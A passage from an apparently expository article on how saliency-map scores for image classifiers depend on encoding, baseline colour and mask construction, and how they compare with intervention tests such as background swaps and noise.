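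If the encoding is inverted, so that 0 stands for white and 1 for black, the object pixels become 0 and the background pixels 0.9. To keep the same output, the model subtracts the sum of the pixel values from 100, which again gives 28. The gradient is −1 everywhere, so input times gradient gives 0 on the object and −0.9 on the background, and r = 0. The plain gradient still gives r = 1.

| Encoding | Output | r, plain gradient | r, input times gradient |
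|---|---|---|---|
| White = 1 | 28 | 1 | 10 |
| White = 0 | 28 | 1 | 0 |

The picture and the model's behaviour are the same in both rows. A foreground-to-background ratio of 10 can therefore simply mean that the object is ten times as bright as the background. Clark and colleagues found the same dependence on encoding when they reversed the colour scale in their watermark study.

An argument for multiplying, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give in *SmoothGrad*, is that a pixel's contribution to the output of a linear model is its value times its weight. In the first encoding, the object therefore contributes 20 of the 28. But they also give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If 0 stands for black, the heatmap can never highlight the ball. They add that multiplying can introduce edges from the picture into a heatmap that had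 none.

Both values of r are correct, but one comes from comparing the image with black and the other from comparing it with white. Painting an object pixel black lowers the output by 1 and painting a background pixel black lowers it by 0.1, so r = 10. Painting an object pixel white changes nothing, while painting a background pixel white raises the output by 0.9, so r = 0. We can't tell from either value whether the model recognises the object.

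Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed a similar effect on a network that recognised handwritten digits. They shifted the encoding from values between 0 and 1 to values between −1 and 0, rather than inverting it. They adjusted the constant terms in the network's first layer to cancel the shift, so the outputs and all the other weights stayed the same. The plain gradient gave identical maps for both versions, but input times gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave different ones. In the brightness example, a shift of −1 also changes the object's value to 0, so r again falls from 10 to 0.

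#### The baseline's colour

In Integrated Gradients, the comparison picture is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest black because a black image contains no objects, although they note that an image of random noise has the same property. For the model that adds up brightness, a pixel's score is its value minus the baseline's value. Different uniform baselines give these results:

| Baseline value | Score on object | Score on background | r, from absolute scores |
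|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | no finite value |
| 0.28 (average of the picture) | 0.72 | −0.18 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 1 |
| 1 (white) | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |

A researcher can get any ratio from zero upwards by choosing the baseline. The completeness check doesn't detect this, because the scores in every row add up to the difference in output between the picture and the baseline.

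The effect also occurs in models that do more than add. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* cites a proof that Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals input times gradient for any non-negatively homogeneous model. In such a model, multiplying the input by any non-negative number multiplies the output by the same number. Networks with ReLU activations and no constant terms are an example.

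Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that with a black baseline, the heatmap for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of any other colour, the heatmap leaves out the parts that match that colour. In their non-image example, a patient's blood sugar level and the baseline are both 0, so blood sugar gets a score of zero even though that level would be fatal.

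They discuss four alternatives to a uniform baseline, each with a drawback:

- The maximum-distance baseline gives each pixel the value farthest from its own. No pixel can match it, but it contains a lot of information about the original picture, so it doesn't represent missing information.
- A blurred copy of the picture favours fine detail, since pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change. The middle of a large, plain object would get almost no saliency.
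- Uniform random noise will match some pixels by chance, and those pixels get low scores.
- Noise centred on the picture's own values has the same problem.

In the brightness example, the maximum-distance baseline gives distances of 1 and 0.9, so r is 1.1. Averaging results over many uniform-noise baselines gives 0.5 on the object and −0.4 on the background, so r is 1.25. Both are close to the plain gradient's answer. But for this model, averaging over many baselines is the same as using their average as the baseline. An object with a value of 0.5 would score zero, so the method now misses mid-grey objects instead of black ones.

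*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) reports that black, white, blurred and random baselines often give inconsistent explanations. It proposes choosing and weighting several baselines for each picture. For a model that only adds, taking a weighted average is still equivalent to using a single baseline, whose colour could now differ between pictures.

The name Integrated Gradients can refer to more than one calculation. Sankaran (2026), in the course notes *Saliency Maps*, defines it as the average gradient along the path, without multiplying by the distance from the baseline. That version gives r = 1 in every row of the table above. But the code in the same notes calls a library function that multiplies by this distance by default and uses a baseline of zero. Because the code first subtracts an average colour from the photograph, zero is a dull grey,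 not the black image the notes describe. A paper that reports a ratio for Integrated Gradients therefore needs to state the baseline's actual colour and whether the average gradient was multiplied by the distance from it.

### When the mask comes from a colour threshold

Suppose a researcher makes a mask by keeping the yellow pixels, for example those where red plus green minus blue is above 1. Pure yellow gets 2, while red, green and white get 1 and black gets 0.

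Suppose a model detects yellow by adding up how far each pixel exceeds the same threshold. Slightly changing a pixel below the threshold doesn't affect the output, so the gradient there is zero. In any picture with some yellow in it, all the saliency is therefore inside the mask, and the mass share is 100%. If there is a yellow sign behind a yellow bird, the mask includes the sign as part of the "object", so the score can't show that the model fails to distinguish birds from signs.

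A model that detects outlines scores lower against this mask. Suppose the picture has 64 by 64 pixels and the object is a yellow square of 10 by 10 pixels, away from the picture's edges. The model responds to the contrast between the pixels just inside the outline and their neighbours just outside. There are 40 such pairs, and changing either pixel in a pair affects the output by the same amount. The plain gradient therefore puts half of its saliency inside the mask, a mass share of 50%.

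With a pass mark of 60%, the colour detector would pass and the outline detector would fail, even if the aim was to recognise the shape. The ratio r is less severe on the outline detector because the background is so large. The outline detector's r is 40, but the colour detector's has no finite value because its background score is zero. The scores also depend on the attribution method. If the background is black, input times gradient gives zero to the pixels just outside the outline, and the outline detector's share rises from 50% to 100%.

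A trained network is unlikely to learn the mask's exact threshold, so a real colour detector would usually score somewhat below 100%. It would still have an advantage over models that use other features. The mask can also leave out parts of the object. A goldfinch has black wings, so a mask of its yellow pixels would count saliency on the wings as background.

#### A background in the same colour

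A hand-traced mask can reverse the bias. Suppose the yellow square is now a bird among yellow leaves, and the mask contains only the bird's 100 pixels. The table shows the same yellow detector's scores as the number of equally yellow background pixels rises.

| Yellow pixels in the background | Mass share on the bird | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | no finite value |
| 300 | 25% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 2.0 |
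| 3,996 (all) | 2% | 1.0 |

The low scores are correct, because the leaves add to the output. But a researcher might conclude from them that the model had learned to associate the bird with its habitat. Training on new backgrounds might then raise the ratio only because they contained less yellow, and the model would still be a yellow detector. If the mask came from a colour threshold instead, it would include the leaves, and the mass share would be 100% in every row.

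### Skin lesions and coloured ink

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) used saliency maps to find the part of an image that mattered to a classifier, then studied that part's colour. They trained classifiers to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using photographs without pen marks or colour charts. They tested whether 40 methods for detecting images unlike the training set would flag photographs that had these marks or charts.

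They assumed that the classifier relied on the lesion. To check this, they applied seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, to a VGG16 network. Every method highlights the lesion in the three photographs they show. They don't report a foreground-to-background ratio or the share of attribution mass that falls on the lesion.

This is reasonable evidence that the saliency was on the lesion in those three photographs. It is weaker evidence about the classifiers in general, and the main experiments used a different network, ResNet18. Lesions tend to be near the middle of the photograph and contrast with the surrounding skin, so a centred blob or an edge filter might have passed the same check. The maps also don't distinguish a classifier that uses the lesion's colour from one that uses its border or texture.

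To measure colour similarity, Anthony and colleagues first outlined the lesions with SAM, the predecessor of SAM2, and a person added prompts until each outline closely matched its lesion. They then averaged the colour of the lesions, which gave a brown with red, green and blue values of 176, 116 and 77, and calculated how far the colours of the ink and the charts were from it. Red, orange and yellow charts counted as similar, and green, blue, black and grey ones as dissimilar.

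Most detection methods did better when the unfamiliar object had a similar colour. One of them, the Mahalanobis score, measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images. Its area under the ROC curve was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

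In the ink comparison, only 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 839 for black. The researchers trained 25 networks and found a highly significant difference between red and green ink, but green also had only 22 photographs. Retraining the network shows that the result doesn't depend on the training run, but not whether another 22 photographs would give the same result.

The colour charts are a better-controlled test because the researchers recoloured the same charts. With the Mahalanobis score, recolouring the similar charts black lowered the area under the curve from 96.7% to 93.8%, and recolouring the dissimilar charts to match the lesions raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%. Both changes are in the expected direction but much smaller than the difference between red and black ink.

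An experiment by Anthony and colleagues with chest X-rays supports the idea that the colour of the trained region matters. The classifiers had to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and small bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones.

These results are about detecting unfamiliar objects. They suggest that colour and brightness affect the networks' internal representations, but they don't show that the skin classifiers use a lesion's colour to decide whether it is malignant. The closest evidence comes from an attempt to reduce the effect, in which training with large random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while small changes lowered it by 0.1. The large changes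 may have removed colour information that the classifiers would otherwise have used, but they could also have made training harder in other ways.

### Partial remedies

One simple improvement is to keep the scores for red, green and blue separate instead of adding them up. In the maze example, this distinguishes the red detector from the green one, but not a detector of red brightness from a detector of lines in the red channel, because the saliency for both falls on the same pixels of the same channel.

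Per-channel maps also have the problem with zeros. Yellow differs from white only in its lack of blue, so a yellow detector has to respond to the blue channel. But pure yellow has a blue value of 0, so input times gradient gives the blue channel a score of zero. The plain gradient would show that adding blue lowers the output.

Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, developed a method called MC-RISE that makes a separate heatmap for each of several chosen colours. It extends RISE by replacing the black in its random masks with several colours, and works as follows:

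1. Lay a coarse grid over the picture and choose at random which cells to cover.
2. Give each of those cells a random colour from the chosen set.
3. Enlarge the grid with soft edges, shift it by a random amount, blend it with the picture and run the classifier.
4. Repeat this many times. For each pixel and colour, take the average confidence when that colour covers the pixel and subtract the average confidence when nothing does.

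Subtracting the second average gives a score close to zero where covering the pixel makes no difference. The score is positive where the colour raises the classifier's confidence and negative where the colour lowers it. For a classifier that recognises a stop sign, the RISE map highlights the area around the word "STOP". The MC-RISE maps also show that red in the outer part of the sign contributes much more than the other colours.

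Masking with several colours comes closer to showing which property matters, because every colour hides the same detail. If red patches leave the confidence high and green patches lower it, the hidden detail alone can't explain the difference. But a green patch on a red sign also creates a new edge, and the classifier may respond to that edge rather than to the colour. The result also covers only the colours tested. Using several colours does avoid a weakness of ordinary RISE, where a black mask over a black object changes nothing.

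The method could also help separate colour from shape if the patches are wider than the object. A yellow patch over the maze's yellow line would keep the colour but erase the line. A yellow detector's output would stay high or rise, while a line detector's would fall.

Making masks by hand or in a simulator, without using colour, fixes only the circular score. It keeps yellow leaves out of the bird's mask and includes the black wings. But if the object is entirely yellow and nothing else in the picture is, a perfect hand-drawn mask and a perfect colour mask contain the same pixels. The yellow detector then scores 100% with either mask, so a better mask helps only if the pictures also include yellow backgrounds or objects that aren't yellow.

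Concept-level attribution is meant to identify the property directly. Concept Relevance Propagation, one of the seven methods in the lesion study, is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that follows relevance through selected channels of a hidden layer. A hidden channel, unlike the red, green and blue input channels, responds to a learned pattern, such as a colour, a texture or a curve. Each hidden channel gets its own heatmap and share of the total relevance. Researchers find out what a channel represents by looking at the image regions where it was most relevant.

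If one hidden channel responds to yellow and another to lines, the method can show how much each contributes, even when their heatmaps are identical. Anthony and colleagues used it only as another check that the saliency was on the lesion. They found by other means that directions in the hidden layers separated similar from dissimilar ink colours. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions reduced the gap in detection for several methods. This shows that the network represents colour, but not that it uses colour to classify lesions.

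Concept-level attribution also depends on a person naming each channel correctly. One channel can respond to several patterns, and the person may not be able to tell from the examples which pattern matters. In the original maze training, every goal is a yellow line, so the most relevant regions for a yellow channel and for a line channel would both show yellow lines. To tell the channels apart, the researcher needs pictures that separate the two properties, such as a green line and a yellow gem.

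## Tests that change the object, its colour or its background

An intervention test changes one part or property of a picture, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. Replacing the yellow line in the maze with a red line and a yellow gem was one such test. These tests directly measure how much a model relies on what was changed, so they can also be used to check heatmaps. If a foreground-to-background ratio tracks reliance, the performance of models with a higher ratio should drop less when the background changes.

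Two studies from 2022 computed both kinds of score for the same networks. The scores disagreed in one study and mostly agreed in the other.

### Noise on the object or on the background

Moayeri and colleagues built their dataset, RIVAL10, mainly to compare how models cope with noise in different parts of a photograph. For a picture x with object mask M, they drew random noise n with a standard deviation of σ and made two versions:

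noisy object = clip(x + n × M)

noisy background = clip(x + n × (1 − M))

"Clip" keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. They used seven values of σ, from 30/255 to 210/255, and drew the noise ten times at each level for about 5,000 test photographs.

The gap between the two accuracies is hard to compare across models, because a model that copes well with all noise, or badly with all noise, has little room for a gap. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided the gap by the largest one possible, and called the result relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

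RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā is the mean of the two. Suppose a model gets 90% right with noisy backgrounds and 70% with noisy objects. The mean is 80%, and the largest possible gap with that mean is 40 points, between 100% and 60%. The actual gap is 20 points, so the RFS is 20/40, or 0.5. If the accuracies were 60% and 40% instead, the gap would be the same but the RFS would be only 0.2, because the largest possible gap with a mean of 50% is 100 points. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowered accuracy more than noise on the background.

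The models were ResNets and vision transformers with different kinds of pretraining. Moayeri and colleagues kept the pretrained weights and trained only a new final layer for the ten classes. Every model then classified more than 90% of the clean test photographs correctly.

The models' RFS differed widely. ResNets with adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, had the lowest RFS. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, had the next lowest. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, also gave both ResNets and transformers a lower RFS than ordinary training did. The transformers' RFS rose as the noise got stronger, while the ResNets' stayed about the same, so how the two families compare depends partly on the noise level.

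Moayeri and colleagues then made Grad-CAM maps for the same models and calculated the IoU between the pixels above 0.5 and the object masks. Average IoU was similar across models. Four other scores, including the mass share, did not separate the models strongly either, although CLIP's transformers consistently scored lower. The adversarially trained ResNets had high saliency scores despite having the lowest RFS. Someone choosing a model by its heatmaps could therefore have picked one of the models most affected by background noise relative to noise on the object.

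They concluded that saliency maps may give an incomplete picture of a model's sensitivity, but acknowledged that they had used only Grad-CAM and ten classes that are easy to tell apart.

The two results can both be right, because they measure different things. Noise destroys the information in the background, but it also adds a pattern that the network has never seen, which could disrupt even a network that ignores ordinary branches. Noise in the background can also affect the object's part of the heatmap, because each cell in a ResNet's last grid draws on a wide area of the photograph. A cell over the bird can therefore depend on the branches around it. The heat then stays on the bird even though the output depends partly on the branches.

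Two further checks suggest that the type of noise does not fully explain the low RFS of the adversarially trained ResNets. When Moayeri and colleagues painted the backgrounds plain grey, these ResNets and SimCLR again lost the most accuracy. The trends were also nearly identical when the researchers adjusted the noise so that large regions did not receive more in total than small ones.

### New backgrounds for cars, birds and products

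Kobs and Hotho's size-normalised score is 0 for a uniform map and 1 when all the saliency is on the object. They trained networks to find photographs of the same item, using five loss functions and three datasets. For each combination of loss function and dataset, they trained one network on the original photographs and one on photographs with random backgrounds. They also tested the networks by replacing the backgrounds of the test photographs with plain colours, gradients and abstract patterns.

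The performance measure is a form of retrieval precision. It counts how many of a photograph's closest matches show the same item and gives more weight to matches near the top of the list. The table shows results averaged over the five loss functions.

| Dataset | Training backgrounds | Precision, original photos | Precision, swapped backgrounds | Share lost | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
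| Cars | Original | 16.7% | 14.4% | 14% | 0.50 |
| Cars | Random | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0.4% | 0.54 |
| Birds (CUB) | Original | 19.7% | 12.2% | 38% | 0.25 |
| Birds (CUB) | Random | 19.7% | 16.4% | 17% | 0.32 |
| Products | Original | 39.3% | 6.3% | 84% | 0.10 |
| Products | Random | 29.6% | 22.1% | 25% | 0.28 |

The two measures generally changed as expected. On all three datasets, training with random backgrounds raised the attribution score and reduced the loss from swapping. Among the ordinary networks, those for cars had the highest score and lost the least from swapping, while those for products had the lowest score and lost the most. Kobs and Hotho suggest that sellers often photograph a product several times in the same place, so the background helps match the pictures.

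The size of the score is less informative. On cars, training on random backgrounds almost eliminated the loss of precision from swapping backgrounds, but raised the score by only 0.04. The ordinary car networks lost 14% of their precision and scored 0.50, while the bird networks trained on random backgrounds lost a similar share, 17%, but scored 0.32. A given score therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of reliance on the background, even with the same attribution method and a correction for the object's size.

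In 14 of the 15 combinations of loss function and dataset, random backgrounds raised both the attribution score and the precision on swapped photographs. The exception was the Multi Similarity loss on cars, where the attribution score fell from 0.52 to 0.50 and precision on swapped photographs fell from 16.25% to 15.48%. Precision on the original photographs fell further, from 18.80% to 15.61%, so the drop caused by swapping shrank from 2.55 points to 0.13. The network became worse at matching cars overall but relied less on the background. A change of 0.02 in the attribution score is too small to show much, but performance on altered photographs can also mislead unless it is compared with performance on the originals.

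The ordinary networks were at a disadvantage in this test because the other networks had been trained on cut-out objects, with artificial edges, pasted onto similar stock photographs. The masks, which came from another network, also missed up to 10% of the object. Kobs and Hotho accept that this might explain part of the loss.

Agreement may be better in this study because the networks shared an architecture and differed only in their training pictures. Moayeri and colleagues compared networks with different architectures and kinds of training, which can change how sharp or patchy a heatmap is. They noticed that the transformers' Grad-CAM maps were much patchier than the ResNets'.

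### Separating the background from the editing

Swapping the background leaves rough edges and can cut off parts of the object. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled for this in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and cut out the objects. They pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of the same class, and onto one from a randomly chosen class. Both versions contain a cut-out on an unfamiliar background, so the difference in accuracy between them shows how much the network depends on a background that fits the class.

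The table gives their results for two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on the nine classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| New background, same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| New background, random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

For the network trained on nine classes, a background from the wrong class lowers accuracy by 14.3 points more than one from the same class. For the network trained on all of ImageNet, the difference is only 6.0 points. Without the same-class control, the two networks would look about equally dependent on the background, because their accuracy drops by 20.7 and 19.9 points between the original pictures and those with random backgrounds. The ImageNet network loses 13.9 of its 19.9 points even when the new background comes from the same class. Kobs and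 Hotho had no equivalent control, so their figures for ordinary networks may overstate the reliance on the background.

An average also doesn't show the effect of the worst backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's.

They also trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds. Its accuracy was 71.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 71.5% with random ones, so it no longer benefited from a matching background. On the original photographs, however, its accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on the originals. Its heatmaps seemed to put more weight on the object, which is consistent with the result with swapped backgrounds, but the paper shows them for only two photographs.

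A network can use a background without depending on it. Among the networks of the time, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on pictures that contained only the background, but they also tended to lose less accuracy when the background was wrong. The more accurate networks would therefore seem more biased in a test that shows only the background, and less biased in one that swaps it.

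### Recognising a jaguar without the jaguar

Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, used a test that shows each part separately. Conservation researchers identify individual jaguars by their coat patterns, which are unique. A network could also match two photographs by their vegetation or by the animal's pose. To measure this, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues divided the network's precision on pictures without the jaguar by its precision on the jaguar alone:

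background-to-foreground ratio = precision on background only / precision on jaguar only

This ratio resembles the inverse of r, but it compares performance instead of saliency. A value of 0.5 means that precision with the background alone is half the precision with the jaguar alone, so lower is better.

The simplest way to remove the jaguar is to paint it black, but this leaves a jaguar-shaped hole that shows its pose and position. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues therefore also had an image generator fill the space with vegetation. These are some of the results:

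| Network | Precision, jaguar only | Precision, background filled in | Ratio, filled in | Ratio, blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| MegaDescriptor | 0.286 | 0.220 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.199 | 0.206 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| I-JEPA | 0.238 | 0.278 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| MiewID-MSv2, fine-tuned | 0.472 | 0.148 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

MiewID-MSv2 and MegaDescriptor were trained on wildlife photographs, while EfficientNetV2-M and I-JEPA are general image networks. For MiewID-MSv2, filling in the hole lowered the ratio from 0.85 to 0.52. Much of the network's apparent reliance on the background therefore came from the silhouette. The ratio rose slightly for two networks without fine-tuning, one of which was EfficientNetV2-M.

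Across 102 networks, the mean ratio was 0.50 with the jaguar blacked out and 0.40 with it filled in. The order of the networks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but the number of networks with a ratio of at least 1 fell from 12 to 3. The leaked outline therefore matters much more for applying a threshold than for ranking networks.

The ratio can also fall when the network still gets about as much from the background as before. Fine-tuning MiewID-MSv2 on cut-out jaguars lowered its ratio from 0.52 to 0.31, but its precision on backgrounds only went from 0.151 to 0.148. The ratio fell almost entirely because the network recognised the coats better. Whether it now relies less on the background depends on what it does when coat and background are both in the picture, which the ratio doesn't measure.

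Another version of MiewID-MSv2 shows how much this can matter. After training on cut-outs with a different loss function, it had a precision of 0.531 on the jaguar alone and a ratio of 0.14, one of the lowest in the study. On ordinary photographs, its precision was only 0.088. The background gave the network almost no useful information, but its presence ruined the matches, presumably because the network had never seen backgrounds in this training. (The paper's tables disagree about the full-photograph precision of a closely related network, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

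Filling the hole can introduce new clues. Xiao and colleagues avoided image generators because one might have learned that a gap in a picture of a flower usually contains an insect, and put the insect back. Instead, they covered the gap with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues used a generator but reduced the risk by asking for dense jungle plants and no animals, and they repeated the process with three random seeds. A patch of generated jungle on a bare riverbank could still reveal where the jaguar had been.

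### Errors with the heat on the background

Some studies combine interventions with heatmaps. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) wanted to know how many of CLIP's mistakes come from the background. Their method sorts a picture's patches into groups, for example seven, by the similarity of their internal representations. It then blocks the network's attention to one group at a time and measures how much this weakens the match between the picture and the class name. The larger the drop, the hotter the group appears on the map.

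Agarwal and colleagues compared the saliency map for CLIP's wrong answer with masks of the object and the background. If the heat overlapped mainly with the background, they counted the error as background-driven. By this measure, the background drove 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimals, a collection meant to show animals in usual and unusual surroundings. In far more of the errors, 46.6% on ImageNet and 60.4% on CounterAnimals, the heat was on the object and CLIP confused similar classes, for example by labelling a chimpanzee as a siamang.

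The CounterAnimals dataset has an easy part and a hard part, and its creators treat lower accuracy on the hard part as a sign that a model relies on backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy part and 46.6% of the hard part, but the shares driven by the background were nearly the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that other differences, such as pose, explain much of the gap in accuracy.

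Their own background test makes this conclusion less certain. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. Mean accuracy fell by 23.8 points, to 52.2%, but only 15.6% of the errors, or about 7.5% of all the pictures, counted as background-driven. Even if all of these errors were new, about 16 points of the drop came from errors in which the heat was mainly on the object, although changing the background had caused the drop.

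There are at least two explanations. The editing model may have altered the animals as well as their surroundings, and the study had no control with a newly generated background of the usual kind. Or CLIP may have relied on the usual background to distinguish similar animals. If it labels a swan on a railway track as a goose, the heat can be on the bird even though the change of background caused the error. In this study, "background-driven" describes where the heat falls, so the term depends on the same inference as any other localisation score.

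The label is also likely to depend on the object's size. When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the objects, the background-driven share rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. CLIP may well rely more on the surroundings when the object is less clear. But a smaller object also leaves more background for the heat to overlap with, so the share should rise somewhat even if the map carried no information.

### A two-by-two test for colour and shape

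Swapping the background can't show whether a network recognises a yellow bird by its colour or its shape, because the bird keeps both. A two-by-two test changes them separately and together, which requires four pictures:

1. the original yellow bird
2. the same bird in blue
3. a yellow object of another shape, with the same area and in the same place
4. that object in blue

The table shows invented scores for the class "goldfinch" from two imaginary models. Both have an r of 4 on the original picture.

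| Picture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, bird shape | 10 | 10 |
| Blue, bird shape | 4 | 2 |
| Yellow, other shape | 9 | 2 |
| Blue, other shape | 3 | 1 |

Let S₁₁ be the score when both properties are kept, S₀₁ when only the shape is kept, S₁₀ when only the colour is kept, and S₀₀ when neither is. Then:

colour effect = ½ × [(S₁₁ − S₀₁) + (S₁₀ − S₀₀)]

shape effect = ½ × [(S₁₁ − S₁₀) + (S₀₁ − S₀₀)]

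interaction = (S₁₁ − S₀₁) − (S₁₀ − S₀₀)

For Model A, the colour effect is 6, the shape effect is 1 and the interaction is 0. Yellow adds 6 points whatever the shape, so this model mostly detects yellow. For Model B, the colour and shape effects are both 4.5 and the interaction is 7. Yellow adds 8 points to a bird shape but only 1 to another shape, so Model B depends on the combination of colour and shape.

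A yellow leaf would score about 9 with Model A and only 2 with Model B. Changing only the colour would not have shown this difference. It would have wrongly suggested that Model B depends more on colour, because Model B loses 8 points and Model A loses 6. The ratio r does not show the difference either, since it is 4 for both models.

The interaction can also be negative. Suppose Model C scores 10, 9, 9 and 1 on the four pictures. Its colour and shape effects are 4.5 each, the same as Model B's, but its interaction is −7. Either property alone is almost enough for Model C, so changing one lowers its score by only 1 point, while changing both lowers it by 9. A researcher who changed one property at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

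The interaction depends on the scale of the output. If the four scores are 4, 2, 2 and 0, the interaction is zero. The standard logistic function converts these scores to probabilities of 0.98, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.50, and the interaction becomes −0.28 because a probability close to 1 has little room to rise. It is therefore better to use the scores before conversion, and to make that choice before seeing the results.

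The pictures need controls too. Changing the hue but not the lightness preserves the feather pattern, and recolouring the bird in a slightly different yellow shows how much the editing itself affects the results. One blue bird and one other shape could be unusual, so the test should use several colours and shapes on many photographs. As in the maze study, networks trained with different seeds may also produce different results.

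Xiao and colleagues tested objects and backgrounds in a similar way. For each photograph, they recorded whether the network correctly classified the whole picture, the object on a random background, and the background alone. For about 35% of the photographs, the network classified the whole picture correctly but misclassified the object on a random background. In some of these cases it also misclassified the background alone, so it needed the object and its background together.

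### What interventions can miss

The result of an intervention applies only to the change the researcher made. A bird on plain grey, a bird covered in noise and a bird in a kitchen are unusual in different ways, and a network may classify one correctly and not another. Retraining part of the network on the altered pictures can help to show whether unfamiliarity is the problem. Moayeri and colleagues trained new final layers on pictures with grey backgrounds. Only the transformers regained their full accuracy, so the ResNets' loss came at least partly from the features below the final layer, which had become less useful.

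It is hard to remove every trace of an object from a picture. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on objects on black backgrounds and tested it on pictures in which a rectangle of black or copied background covered the object. It was right about 23% of the time, twice the chance level of 11%, apparently because the size of the rectangle was a clue to the class. The object's outline is a stronger clue. A network trained on the larger nine-class collection scored 34% when a black box covered the object and 56% when the black area followed its outline, though part of that difference may come from the extra background visible around the outline.

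When cues are redundant, as in Model C, removing one can fail to reveal that a model uses it. RIVAL10 has separate masks for attributes such as beaks, ears and wheels, and Moayeri and colleagues painted these grey one at a time. Accuracy usually fell by less than 1%, and the largest average drop for any group of models was about 3.5%. They took this as a sign that the attributes matter little to the classifiers. But a network that can recognise a bird from its beak, wings or tail would also do well with only the beak missing. Covering several attributes together would help distinguish these explanations.

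A large effect doesn't prove that a network learned a shortcut either, because the background could be a suppressor variable, as in the two-pixel example. The test also can't show whether the network should use the background, because that depends on where people will use the network, as with the traffic signs.

### What a saliency ratio adds

Heatmaps take little computation. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one backward pass per photograph, while the noise test on RIVAL10 ran the model 140 times per photograph, covering seven noise levels, ten draws and two regions. A single background swap takes only one extra run, but someone has to choose the new backgrounds and check the cut-outs. A saliency ratio also needs masks, but small errors in them don't create a strange-looking picture for the model.

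The heatmap also shows which parts of the photograph to examine. Adding noise or replacing the background changes everything around the object at once, so these tests can't separate the effect of a twig from that of a bird feeder. In the noise test on RIVAL10, ships and birds had low foreground sensitivity. The heatmaps for the lowest-scoring photographs highlighted water and feeders, suggesting that the models relied on them. The saliency scores therefore helped explain differences between classes, although they did not distinguish between the models.

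A low ratio is a useful starting point for an intervention. If the heatmap highlights a feeder, a researcher can remove only the feeder and see whether the network still recognises the bird. Removing a patch of leaves of the same size shows how much the editing itself affects the output. If the output changes much more without the feeder than without the leaves, the network relies on the feeder in that photograph. If it doesn't, the heatmap may have been wrong, or the twigs may have been enough for the network to recognise the bird. Removing both the feeder and the twigs would test the second explanation.
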